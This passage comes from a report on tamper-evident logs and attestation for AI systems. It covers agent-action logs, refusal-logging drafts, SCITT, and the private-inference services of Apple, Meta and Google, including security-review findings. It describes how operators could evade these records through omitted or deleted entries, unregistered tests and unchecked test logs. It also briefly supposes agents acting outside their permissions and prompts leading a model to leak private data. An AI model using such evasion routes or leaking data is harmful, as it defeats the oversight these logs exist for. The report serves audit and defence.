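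If the company never registered the tenth test, the log contains nine plans and nine results, and nothing looks wrong. The company might even have run all ten in February, seen the bad score, and registered only the other nine.

An outside evaluator can keep the questions secret, as in the Google pilot, so that the company can't rehearse the exact test. An enclave could also log the start of each run before it produces a score, so that if the company stopped a run halfway, the log would show a start with no result. But the company still has the weights, so it can write similar questions and try them on its own machines.

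## Prototypes and draft standards for logging what AI systems do

Even a safety test run honestly covers only the prompts its designers thought of. Once a model is in use, it may answer millions of requests a day, and an AI agent may also send emails, change files and run programs. If one of those actions does harm, the only record of it is usually an ordinary log that the operator can edit.

Researchers have built prototypes that keep records of AI systems' actions in Merkle trees. In June 2026 the IETF published a standard for sending signed records of any kind to an outside log. Most proposals for applying the standard to AI are still drafts by individuals or small organisations. The hardest problem for these proposals is ensuring that the logs are complete, because a system can act without logging the action.

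### A log on the user's own computer

In *Right to History*, independent researcher Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete record of what AI agents do on their own computers, where no cloud provider keeps a log. Zhang's prototype, PunkGo, treats every agent as untrusted and is the only program that can write to the log.

Suppose a user lets an agent edit the files in one folder. The agent edits a file and reports the change to PunkGo, which then

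1. checks that the agent has permission to make that kind of change in that folder,
2. charges the action to the agent's budget, at 15 units for an edit,
3. adds an entry to a Merkle tree with the same structure as a certificate log's,
4. returns a receipt with the entry's position and digest.

The budget stops one agent from flooding the log. Users can also choose which kinds of action need their approval. If a user rejects a request, the agent still loses a fifth of the budget the action would have used, so repeated requests use up its budget.

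On a desktop computer, PunkGo took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds to record a typical action and handled about 400 actions a second. Zhang expects a personal agent to take hundreds or a few thousand actions a day, which is well below that rate. An inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries contained 14 digests, or 448 bytes, and took 19 milliseconds to produce. But the prototype loads every digest in the tree each time it records an action, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because filling the log took too long. An agent that took 1,000 actions a day would reach that size in 100 days.

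Zhang also changed an entry directly in the database, and its digest no longer matched the tree. This check catches an intruder who alters only one entry, but it would not catch someone with administrator rights, who could rebuild the whole tree. Zhang leaves such attackers out of the threat model, so a court that received the log would have to trust the computer's owner. PunkGo can export signed roots for an outside party to keep, which would remove much of this weakness, but the prototype does not yet have one.

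PunkGo's log also omits rejected actions. In one of Zhang's tests, five of the 20 actions submitted were outside the agent's permissions. PunkGo logged the other 15 but rejected these five without making an entry, though an investigator would probably want to see them most. Zhang argues that charging for each attempt discourages agents from probing for weaknesses, and suggests logging rejections as an option. But PunkGo checks permissions before it charges the agent, so by Zhang's description the agent doesn't seem to be charged for forbidden attempts.

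Agents edit files and run programs themselves, and PunkGo logs the actions they report without checking what happened on the computer. Unless a separate sandbox stopped it, an agent could edit a file in a forbidden folder. The edit would be missing from the log whether or not the agent reported it, because PunkGo rejects reports of forbidden edits and can't detect unreported ones.

### Receipts that survive a crash

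RuntimeGuard-AI, the tool in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, records the decisions of a filter that allows or blocks requests to an AI system. It addresses when a system can truthfully confirm that a record exists, a practical question that PunkGo's tests leave aside. If the system answers a request before saving the record to disk, a power failure between the two steps destroys the record of an answer already sent. Waiting until the record is saved avoids this but slows the system down.

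Certificate logs faced a similar choice, and Static CT logs add the certificate before issuing a receipt. RuntimeGuard-AI lets the operator choose, and its signed receipt states whether the computer had confirmed saving the record. On an Apple M4 Pro chip, with four workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes, the choice had a large effect:

| What happens before the system answers | Typical delay | Requests per second |
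|---|---|---|
| The filter decides, with no record | 0.001 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| The tool signs a record but doesn't wait for the disk | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| The tool signs a record and waits for the disk | 16 milliseconds | 240–244 |

Adding workers did not help, because the tool writes records one at a time to keep them in order. With eight workers, it still handled about 243 requests a second, and the typical delay doubled to 32 milliseconds. That is about 21 million requests a day, enough for many companies' internal tools but not for a popular chatbot.

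The tool later groups records into batches. It signs the Merkle root of each batch together with a digest of the previous batch's statement, which takes 97 milliseconds for 100,000 records. Anyone who kept a receipt can ask the operator for the matching record and its inclusion proof, so the operator can't drop that record undetected. However, the receipt goes to the program that made the request, which may belong to the same operator. The operator could also suppress a record before sealing the batch, or sign two versions of the history. Outside witnesses could expose the two versions, but the prototype doesn't have any witnesses.

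An earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI described zero-knowledge proofs and reported speeds that the released prototype did not match. The new version drops the proofs and makes narrower claims, with measurements for each. It doesn't claim to show that the filter's decision was right or that a model ran.

### Separate records for a decision and its effect

An entry that reads "payment blocked" could mean several things. Perhaps an AI system decided to block the payment, or sent an instruction to block it, or received confirmation that the payment had stopped. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a format with a separate record for each stage:

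- A Decision record states what the AI system decided and on what basis.
- A Control record reports that someone sent or received the instruction.
- An Execution record reports what the payment software did.
- An Effect record reports what an observer found afterwards, for example that the money was still in the account.

If the log contains the decision and the sender's Control record but nothing from the payment software, it doesn't show whether the payment was stopped. The format also puts a digest of the authorised action in the Control record and one of the performed action in the Execution record. If the system authorised a block on one payment and the software blocked another, the digests would differ.

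Abak defines three levels of assurance. At the lowest, a record has the right structure and its digest matches its contents, but anyone can forge a record that passes these checks. The middle level adds a signature from a key the reader has chosen to accept. At the highest, an independent witness has also signed the latest point in the chain of records, so the producer can't remove records from the end of the chain unnoticed. A producer can still sign a false report, and Abak states that no level establishes that a record is true.

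AIREP is experimental. Independent developers have built software that writes an older version of the format and software that reads the newer one, so they have not yet shown that one team can use a record written by another.

### SCITT, a log for any signed statement

Each of these prototypes has its own format, and the operator or user normally keeps the log. A common standard could let one outside organisation keep logs for many AI systems. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is meant to be such a standard. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines SCITT as a generalisation of Certificate Transparency. The IETF published the document as RFC 9943 in June 2026. It is a Proposed Standard, so it has the IETF's consensus, unlike the AI drafts that build on it.

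| SCITT's term | What it means | In Certificate Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Whoever makes and signs a statement | Certificate authority |
| Signed statement | A claim about something, with the issuer's signature | Certificate |
| Transparency service | The organisation or system that keeps the log | Log |
| Registration policy | The rules for what the log accepts | The certificate must trace back to a known authority |
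| Receipt | Signed proof that the statement is in the log | The log's receipt, which in the 2013 design is only a promise |

Suppose an image generator refuses to make a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe. The record of that refusal could pass through SCITT as follows:

1. The company's software writes a statement that it refused a request with a certain digest at 14:05. The statement names the company as issuer and the image generator as its subject.
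2. The software signs the statement. If the text is too sensitive to share, the company can sign a digest of it instead.
3. The company sends the statement to a transparency service. The service checks the signature against its list of acceptable issuers and applies its registration policy, which might require every refusal to carry a timestamp.
4. The service adds the statement to its log and only then issues a receipt. For a log of eight entries, the receipt contains three digests, the same as an inclusion proof for a certificate log of that size.
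5. The company attaches the receipt to the statement. An auditor who has the service's public key can check both without contacting the service.

The service must also put its registration policy and its list of acceptable issuers in the log. Auditors could then compare what it accepted with the rules in force at the time to see whether it had let a favoured company skip a check.

Birkholz and colleagues wrote with software suppliers in mind but allow for other uses. Their design still requires considerable trust in each service, and a company may run its own. Every reader must see the same history, but the method for ensuring this depends on the log's data structure. The log must be append-only, except that a service whose signing key has been stolen may roll it back to a point before the theft and start again with a new key.

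They also acknowledge that issuers can lie, and can register some statements and hold back others. They advise relying parties not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This works when someone needs the statement, such as a customer who won't install software without one. An unlogged certificate is likewise almost useless. But a refusal or an image is just as effective whether or not it is logged.

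### The drafts for AI, and who wrote them

Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and it has no standing at the IETF until a working group adopts it. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed one finished standard, three other documents that the SCITT group had adopted, and 39 related drafts that it had not adopted. About half of the 39 mention AI models or agents in their titles. One would apply SCITT to evaluation criteria fixed before a test run, much like the test plans that researchers have proposed registering. Others cover algorithmic trading and hardware supply chains.

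*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for logging refusals. The draft is an individual submission by Tokachi Kamimura of the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan, who revised it on 24 October 2026. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation, and VeritasChain has not checked its own proof of concept against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of evidence in this format.

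A scandal in January 2026 over Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, prompted the proposal. Kamimura's January version, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (2026), reports that Grok produced about 4.4 million images in nine days. Outside analysts estimated that at least 41% were sexualised and 2% showed minors. When xAI said that its safeguards were working, regulators had to rely on the company's own reports, user complaints and outsiders' tests, and nobody outside xAI could check how many requests Grok had refused.

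The refusal draft belongs to a broader scheme, set out in July in Kamimura (2026), *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*. VAP arranges existing IETF standards, with no new cryptography, in three layers, which protect the records from tampering, describe who decided what and on which inputs, and help several organisations settle who was responsible. Like the refusal draft, it is Kamimura's individual submission and has not been adopted. A related draft, Yamakawa (2026), *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, adapts the scheme to AI for lawyers. It comes from the company AILEX and VeritasChain, which has no special authority over internet standards, and its March version was due to expire in September.

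*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) takes a different approach to refusals by recording tests of software that controls what AI agents may do, rather than everyday requests from users. Jaryn Sabey of Continuity Laboratories submitted the current version as an individual in July 2026.

The operator starts a fresh copy of the software and attacks it, for example by trying to change its rules without permission. A successful attack would add an entry such as "AmendmentRatified" to the software's event log. The operator publishes a signed file with the attack, the exact error message and the complete event log, so anyone can check that the log contains no such entry. The operator is also supposed to publish any attack that succeeds.

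A dishonest operator might publish the same successful test every month. To prevent this, each test starts from a 32-byte seed, which determines the identifiers in the event log. A log from last month would have the wrong identifiers for this month's seed. But the operator runs the tests and signs the results, so someone who held all the keys could write a new log with the right identifiers without running the attack. The file also doesn't show which version of the software the operator tested. Sabey acknowledges that the format relies on the operator's honesty, and suggests that independent testers could sign the results in future.

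| Feature | PunkGo | RuntimeGuard-AI | SCITT | Kamimura's refusal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | Yes, unless someone with administrator rights rebuilds the tree | Yes, for batches an auditor has already seen | Required, with an exception after key theft | Yes, once events reach the SCITT log |
| Independent operator | Independent of the agent, but run by the user | No, the operator keeps the records | Possible, not required | Possible, not required |
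| Public reading | Only what the user exports | No public service | Each service controls access | Restricted access suggested |
| Defence against split views | None yet | None | Required, method left open | Comparing roots and using several logs suggested |
| Refusal of unlogged items | No, agents act outside the program | No, software can bypass the filter | Recommended to relying parties | No |
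| Readers able to spot a wrong entry | The user, by checking the computer | Auditors can check records, not whether the decision was right | Depends on the statement | The person who made the request |

### One outcome for every attempt

Kamimura tries to make refusal records complete by requiring two entries for each request. The system logs an attempt when the request arrives, before any safety check. Afterwards it logs one of three outcomes, which are a refusal, a generated result or an error. Each logged attempt must have exactly one outcome, so an auditor can check that

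attempts = refusals + generated results + errors.

Suppose an image generator receives ten requests. It refuses three, makes six images and crashes once, so the log should contain ten attempts and ten outcomes, and 10 = 3 + 6 + 1. One of the six images is a fake nude of a real person, and the company wants to hide it. Whether the rule exposes the company depends on what it logs for that request:

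| Entries for the hidden image | Total attempts | Total outcomes | Does the rule expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt with no outcome | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| An attempt with both a refusal and a generated result | 10 | 11 | Yes |
| An attempt with a false refusal | 10 | 10 | No |
| Nothing | 9 | 9 | No |

An auditor has to match each attempt to its outcome, because the totals can be equal by accident. If one of ten attempts had two outcomes and another had none, the log would still contain ten attempts and ten outcomes.

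The rule is useful against software that reliably logs requests when they arrive but loses or hides some of the results. It works less well when the company can explain a missing outcome, since an attempt may still be waiting for a human reviewer. Kamimura sets no deadline and asks only that companies document how long outcomes normally take, so a company could leave an awkward attempt open for months.

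A company might also log the attempt and its outcome correctly and later delete both. Both totals would then be nine, so the rule would not detect the deletion. If the entries had already reached an outside log, a consistency proof would expose it. But for a basic version of the scheme, Kamimura suggests storing events locally and registering them once a day, which gives a company up to a day to delete the pair. The strictest version registers events with several services within seconds.

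If the company never logs an attempt, the log shows no deletion and still matches its earlier roots. Numbering the entries doesn't expose the omission, because the software gives the next number to the next request it logs. Kamimura conceded in January that the scheme alone cannot detect a system that "bypasses logging entirely". The October version repeats this and withdraws an earlier statement that logging attempts first "prevents" selective logging.

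Merkle tree proofs can reveal missing records only if those records had already entered the log. The July framework is less careful about this limit. Kamimura writes there that inclusion and consistency proofs make it possible to detect attempts to omit records, and lists Merkle tree proofs as the answer to incomplete logs. In October, Kamimura described the framework's completeness more narrowly, as a property of batches that a company has already committed to an outside service.

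### Finding the requests that were never logged

Kamimura suggests trusted execution environments as one remedy. The company would run its image generator inside a protected environment with software that logs every request before passing it on, and the hardware would sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it was running. This would show that the attested machine logs its requests, but the company could run a second copy of the generator elsewhere without the logging software. Kamimura accepts that attestation alone can't establish that the log is complete.

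Users could help find unlogged attempts if each received a receipt. The January version included receipts for users whose requests the system had refused. A user who had no receipt, or whose request was missing from the log, would have evidence against the company. Domain owners search certificate logs because a false certificate harms them. But the person with the best evidence of an unlogged fake nude may be the user who asked for it, who has little reason to report it, and the victim never had a receipt.

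An auditor could avoid this problem by posing as a user, sending requests that the system ought to refuse, keeping the results and looking for each request in the log. This would expose a missing attempt or a false record of a refusal, because the auditor would have the image. As with SciCheck's random reruns of training, about 300 requests would probably be enough to catch a company that left out one in a hundred at random. A company that could recognise the auditor's account, or that hid only a few particular images, would be much more likely to escape detection.

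Another check is to compare the log with a separate count, such as billing records. If a customer paid for 10,000 images in a month but the log shows only 9,200 requests from that customer, the company would have to explain the other 800, though the bills would not show what was in them. This works best when the customer keeps the bills, since a company that controlled both sets of records could make them agree.

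Refusing unlogged items would be stronger than any of these checks, as it is for certificates. An app could refuse to show an image unless it came with a receipt matching its digest, or an online shop could reject an agent's order unless it came with a receipt for the action. A company could still supply unlogged images to people using other software, but images for users of the ordinary app would need a record. None of the drafts requires such refusals, and Kamimura's format makes even the digest of a generated image optional.

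Checks by outsiders also raise a privacy problem. The draft requires companies to record a plain digest of each prompt and forbids them to store its text, but someone who suspects what a user typed can still test the guess by comparing digests. Kamimura proposes limiting who can search the log and how often, which would also restrict outside monitors. Using a commitment with a random value instead would prevent guessing, and the company could give that value to the user so the user could still find the entry.

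### Why log an answer that may be wrong?

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* objects that recording an AI system's answers doesn't make them trustworthy. If a medical system recommends 50 milligrams of a drug when the right dose is 5, a perfect log will contain the wrong dose. A company might also use the log to advertise its system as "verifiable", and customers might take that to mean "correct".

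People who build these logging systems mostly accept that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it, as Birkholz and colleagues write. Zhang argues that a log is still worth having because it permanently records who claimed what, when and with whose permission. If a patient were injured after an AI system recommended a dose of 50 milligrams, for example, the hospital could use the log to prove what the system had recommended, and the company that runs the system couldn't change the entry to 5. If the entry also named the model version, the company could search for other patients who had received advice from the same version.

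That reply is convincing when the person harmed, or someone acting for them, can obtain the record and sue the company, but less so when the log is the only evidence that a safeguard works. A log of a million refusals shows only that the provider's software recorded them, and a regulator would still need to send its own requests to check whether the entries are true.

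## Logs in use for AI services at Apple, Google and Meta

iPhones, WhatsApp and Google's Pixel phones already automatically withhold certain private requests from an AI server until its software has passed a check. Apple, Meta and Google each keep a log of that software or have another company keep one.

All three companies built these services because encryption can't hide a request from the company whose server answers it. A phone can run a small model, but a large one needs a data centre, and a server there has to decrypt a request before answering it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that announced its service, points out that outsiders usually can't check a company's promise not to keep requests. A routine update could also break that promise without anyone outside noticing.

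Remote attestation gives the phone a signed digest of the server's software, but the phone also needs a list of digests to accept. A public log gives every phone the same list, whereas a company that sent each phone its own list could approve a special version of the software for one person.

Someone inside the company who wanted to copy a journalist's requests would need a server running altered software, which would have a different digest. The journalist's phone won't send requests to that server unless the digest is in the log. If the digest is logged, researchers can see the unexpected release and examine it.

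These logs protect users' data. They don't record which safety tests a company ran, how the model scored or why the company released it. Phones would therefore accept an untested model as long as the company kept its log correctly.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, sends its harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Apple originally ran PCC only on servers with its own chips. It works like this:

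1. Apple computes digests of all the code in a new release of the server software and publishes them in an append-only log.
2. When a server starts, its security chip allows only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. The chip also guards the server's decryption keys, so nobody can copy them.
3. A user's phone asks for a server through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address. The phone receives a short list of available servers.
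4. The phone compares each server's attested digests with the releases in the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching release can read it.
5. A server answers the request and deletes it.

In step 4, the phone does the job that a browser does for certificates. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so researchers may at first have only the digest of a version already in use. They could still detect a cleaned-up copy published later, because it would not match the digest.

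Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers use a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 GB of memory to examine the releases. They can check the log's consistency, download any release, start it in a virtual machine and try requests on demonstration models. Apple has also published the source code of some important parts, including the program on the phone that enforces the check. It offers up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks and up to $100,000 to anyone who gets a server to run code missing from its attestation.

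Researchers can therefore look for a wrong entry by examining the software it records. A version that secretly copied requests would have to contain code for doing so, but finding that code could be slow because Apple publishes most of the software only in compiled form.

Apple also logs the keys that phones use to encrypt requests for the relay, according to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. A server could tell users apart despite the relay by giving every phone a different key, and a public log of the keys would reveal this.

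Users have to rely on people's inspections for evidence that nobody has tampered with Apple's servers, because a log of software can't show this. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which Ernst & Young audited, covers the process for bringing servers into service between May 2025 and April 2026.

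### Apple's software on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to data centres it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that its newest models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini models, and that the most demanding requests now go to Google Cloud. The servers there use Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX (which Atlas also uses to protect training records) and Google's Titan security chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who work at Google Cloud, write that Apple and Google built the platform together to meet Apple's security and transparency goals.

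Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only versions that it has approved. To guard against tampered-with hardware, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that PCC uses. Anyone who slipped an altered server into the data centre would have to either leave it out of the ledger or create an entry that investigators could find later. Apple calls the ledger cryptographically verifiable but does not say who may read it.

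For components that could leak users' data if compromised, attestation depends on security hardware from at least two independent vendors. An attacker who extracted the secret keys from one vendor's chips would still have to defeat another's.

Apple planned to phase in these protections during a preview over the summer, so early users relied on an unfinished system. The announcement didn't list which protections would come last. Apple also promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live servers through its rewards programme, and update its security guide later in 2026.

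### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. An AI system that summarised the messages on an ordinary Meta server would undo that protection. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, which runs the AI inside trusted execution environments. Another company keeps the log.

WhatsApp first used it to summarise unread messages and suggest wording. In May 2026 Meta extended it to whole conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, through a new feature called Incognito Chat. Until then, users' questions to Meta AI in WhatsApp went outside the app's encryption. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes the change as potentially significant. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta planned to roll out the feature over the following months.

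Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised in October 2026) describes how the company releases a new artifact, its term for a file such as a program, model or prompt.

1. Meta archives the artifact and sends its digest to the network company Cloudflare.
2. Cloudflare adds the digest to its log with the time and the next number in a sequence, signs it and returns the signature.
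3. Meta's server checks the artifact against the signed digest before loading it. It includes the signature in its attestation, which the server's AMD processor also signs.
4. The WhatsApp app has Cloudflare's public key built in. It refuses to send anything unless both companies' signatures are valid and the server is running the software they describe.

The app checks only the first server, which holds the prompts and coordinates the work. That server makes the same checks on the server that runs the language model. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that the firm found flaws in the system before its launch and that Meta has since patched them.

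Each signature applies to one type of artifact, so nobody can present Cloudflare's signature for a prompt as approval for a server program. Signatures expire after weeks for the basic server software and after months for models. If Meta finds a security hole sooner, it can add the faulty version to a list of revoked artifacts, which it publishes every three hours. Cloudflare also signs the list, and that signature lasts 24 hours, so a server can't keep using an old list for long.

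Cloudflare's independence is an advantage over Apple's design, but its log is technically weaker. Meta explains in a footnote that the log is "a simple log maintained by a third party", with no Merkle tree. The app therefore checks Cloudflare's signature but gets no proof that the digest is part of a larger history. Anyone can ask Cloudflare for the latest entry numbers and their times, but no consistency proof shows that Cloudflare has left older entries unchanged. If Cloudflare cooperated with Meta, or someone stole Cloudflare's key, they could sign a version of the software that spies on users and keep its entry hidden.

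WhatsApp users can partly protect themselves against this by turning on reports that record what they sent, the attestation of the server's software, and Cloudflare's numbered, timestamped signature. A suspicious user could give the report to a researcher, who would check whether the software matched any of Meta's releases. If Cloudflare had signed a digest that matched no release, that would be evidence against both companies. But the reports are off by default, and they contain the user's messages, which many people would not want to hand over.

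Some information leaves the protected environment by design. If a question needs recent facts, the model writes a search query, which goes unencrypted to Meta and then to a search company. Each query can have up to 100 characters, and the model can send up to five per request. Meta doesn't link the queries to the user's identity, and users can read them or turn searching off. Someone who asks about an illness may still reveal it to Meta, even though the server is running exactly the software in the log.

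### Secret weights and prompts in Cloudflare's log

Cloudflare's log is the nearest working example of a public record of confidential AI files. It already held digests of prompts in 2025, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), another security firm's review of the message-summary service. Under the October 2026 rules, Meta logs every type of artifact but doesn't let outsiders inspect all of them:

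| Artifact | Digest in Cloudflare's log | Who can inspect the file |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Yes | "Eligible researchers", sometimes after a delay for security fixes |
| Lists of revoked artifacts | Yes | Eligible researchers |
| Identities of authorised servers | Yes | Eligible researchers |
| Model weights | Yes | Meta keeps them internally |
| System prompts | Yes | Meta keeps them internally |

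A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Suppose a regulator suspects that Meta's prompt in March included an instruction to recommend Meta's own products, and demands a copy. If Meta handed over a milder prompt, its digest would not match the one Cloudflare signed in March. If someone leaked the prompt instead, a journalist with the signed digest could confirm that the copy was genuine.

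The log should also be complete, which is unusual for a record of what an AI company does. The servers load only prompts and weights with signed digests, and phones refuse to connect to servers that don't comply. As long as the hardware and Cloudflare's key are secure, Meta can't use unlogged weights to answer a WhatsApp user, though it could still run unlogged experiments elsewhere.

Outsiders can see that Meta has changed a model or prompt, but not what the change does. Meta argues that the secrecy is limited because none of the private files contains code, and the weights are in a format that can't contain it. A hostile prompt therefore couldn't install a program that copied messages. But it could still lead the model to put private details into its search queries, which can hold 500 characters per request. Users could catch this by reading the queries, but researchers can't check for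 it in advance because they never see the prompt.

The same arrangement could enforce safety testing. An evaluator could test a model and sign the digest of its weights, and the app could refuse any model without that signature, much as the customer's enclave does in *Attestable Audits*. Phones and servers already check one outside signature on the weights, so adding another would need little new cryptography. Meta would have to agree to the rule, and someone would have to decide which tests were good enough.

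### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones. Users can see in the phone's settings when a feature has used the service. Google's launch post, *Private AI Compute*, emphasises that the service runs on Google's own AI chips and on the infrastructure behind Gmail and Search.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the company publishes digests of the servers' application programs in a public ledger before those programs handle any requests. But the phone doesn't decide whether to trust a server by looking in the ledger. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by NCC Group, trace what happens instead:

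1. The phone encrypts its connection with a public key built into its software.
2. The matching private key stays in Keystore, an internal Google system, which uses it only on behalf of servers that have an authorisation token.
3. Another internal system, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the hardware's attestation of the server's software.

The phone connects only to servers that Google has approved, but it relies on Google's assurance that the approval was proper. This protects users well against a single dishonest employee. Google as a company could still have Borg Prime approve a version that copied people's data, and the phone would not detect it. Anderson and colleagues consider some trust in Google unavoidable because it designs the chips that have to read each request.

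Google also tracks the approved versions of the software in an internal log called T-Log. At the time of the review, checking T-Log required access to Google's own systems, so only Google and the auditors it admitted could do so. Others could see new digests appear in the public ledger, but had to rely on those auditors to examine the programs and source code behind them.

In later releases, Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence from both phone and server, and confirm that it listed only programs that Google had approved and outsiders could examine. That would bring the service much closer to Apple's. Google also planned to open more of its code to inspection and to pay researchers who found flaws in the service.

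In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced storage that lasts between sessions, so that an assistant can remember a user across devices (Pogorelec, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, 2026). The 2025 design discarded a user's data at the end of each session, so an attacker who broke in later would find no old requests. If a service keeps users' data for months, a bad update could expose much more than one conversation, so it matters more that outsiders can inspect each version of the software.

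| Feature | Apple | Meta | Google, as launched in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | Yes, researchers can check it | No, a simple log without a Merkle tree | Only admitted auditors can check the internal log |
| Independent operator | No, Apple | Yes, Cloudflare | No, Google |
| Public reading | Yes, digests and later the software | Entry numbers and times, with programs for eligible researchers | Digests only |
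| Defence against split views | Researchers can compare what they see, but the 2024 design names no witnesses | No witnesses, but users can export signed reports | None described |
| Refusal of unlogged items | Yes, by the device | Yes, by the app | The phone refuses servers without Google's internal approval |
| Readers able to spot a wrong entry | Researchers who examine the software | Researchers for programs, only Meta for weights and prompts | Auditors whom Google admits |

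### Google's draft standard for transparency claims

More companies may soon offer similar services. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing one, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published white papers on the subject. Customers will find the services hard to compare if each company describes its transparency differently.

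Google's engineers have proposed a common format in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), which they revised on 16 September. The lead author is Ben Laurie of Certificate Transparency. The document is an individual Internet-Draft that the IETF has not adopted. In their slides for an IETF meeting, *A standard for transparency and falsifiability for privacy and security infrastructure*, they suggested four working groups that might take it on, including the one responsible for SCITT.

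A company using the format would publish a signed file that lists the parts of its system, the threats to each part and the defence against each threat. It would also rate the evidence for each defence:

| Level | Evidence that outsiders can examine |
|---|---|
| 1 | The program's digest is in a public log that witnesses could sign |
| 2 | Level 1, and outsiders can run the program in a test environment |
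| 3 | The complete source code for that version is public |
| 4 | Level 3, and the code can be rebuilt into the same program, with a signed record of how the company built it |
| 5 | A computer has checked a mathematical proof about the design or the program |

A system's overall rating is the lowest rating given to any defence in the file. In the draft's example, a company rates its protection of data in transit at 4 and its protection against altered code at 2, so the system's overall rating is 2. By these definitions, most of Apple's server software seems to qualify for level 2, since researchers can run it and find its digest in the log. Google's service at launch would reach level 1 at most.

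The engineers want claims to be falsifiable, meaning an outsider could easily devise a test that would expose a false one. This is close to the "verifiable claims" of the 2020 report, but with specific kinds of evidence. They also recommend that several independent witnesses sign the log, which none of the three services' published designs include.

Companies would rate themselves, and independent evaluators would check the evidence. The levels are not strictly cumulative. The definitions of levels 3 and 5 don't mention a log, so a company could claim level 5 for a proof about its encryption method without logging the program that uses it.

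Rating a system by its lowest-rated component also gives companies a reason to leave components out. Suppose a company could support level 2 for its server programs but only level 1 for its secret model weights. Listing both would give the system a rating of 1, but leaving out the weights would raise it to 2, and the signature on the file would be just as valid. An evaluator would have to know the system well enough to notice the omission.

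## What security reviews found in Meta's and Google's logs

Before launching WhatsApp's Private Processing, Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine the service and gave them the source code. In 2025 the firms found that WhatsApp's software wasn't checking Cloudflare's log properly. Phones would have accepted an entry from the wrong log, an entry for an old program with a known security hole, or no entry at all.

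Meta fixed those faults. Two other weaknesses in the log were unresolved in Trail of Bits' final report, and they would matter more in a log of AI safety records than in WhatsApp. NCC Group also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, where even auditors given access by Google had difficulty checking the log.

### The Trail of Bits review

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the Trail of Bits review. Six consultants worked on it from 3 to 28 February 2025, for 12 engineer-weeks in total. They spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the system as it ran in Meta's network, and four on the code of the app and servers. They assumed that an attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the machines. In April and May they spent another five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes, and delivered the final report on 26 August.

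They found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing or that the servers kept it afterwards. They also listed 28 findings, of which they rated 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational, meaning no immediate risk. By the final report Meta had resolved 16, partly resolved 4 and left 8 unresolved. Six findings concern the log:

| Finding | Problem | Severity | Status in August 2025 |
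|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Outsiders couldn't rebuild the server software from public source code | High | Partly resolved |
| 19 | Digests of prompts and weights left out the file names | Low | Unresolved |
| 20 | Phones and servers didn't check which log a proof came from | High | Resolved |
| 21 | Log entries never expired | Informational | Resolved |
| 23 | The service started even when a file failed its check | Low | Resolved |
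| 27 | Nothing linked one state of the log to the next | Informational | Unresolved |

NCC Group's consultants spent 115 person-days reviewing the same service in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end of the review. Three of the findings concern the log, and Meta fixed all three.

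### Checks that let bad software through

Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, including some for testing. Each signed entry includes the name of its log, but phones and servers did not check it. A Meta employee could have entered a harmful program in a test log that nobody monitored, and phones would have accepted Cloudflare's signature on it. Researchers would have missed the program because they would have been reading a different log.

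Phones now accept only names on a built-in list, but the two firms disagree about whether this is enough. Bakos Lang and colleagues say the software checks the name against those that suit the type of server it expects, which prevents anyone from sending a request to the wrong type. Hess and colleagues agree that Meta has fixed the worst of the problem, but say that a phone still can't restrict a request to one particular type of server.

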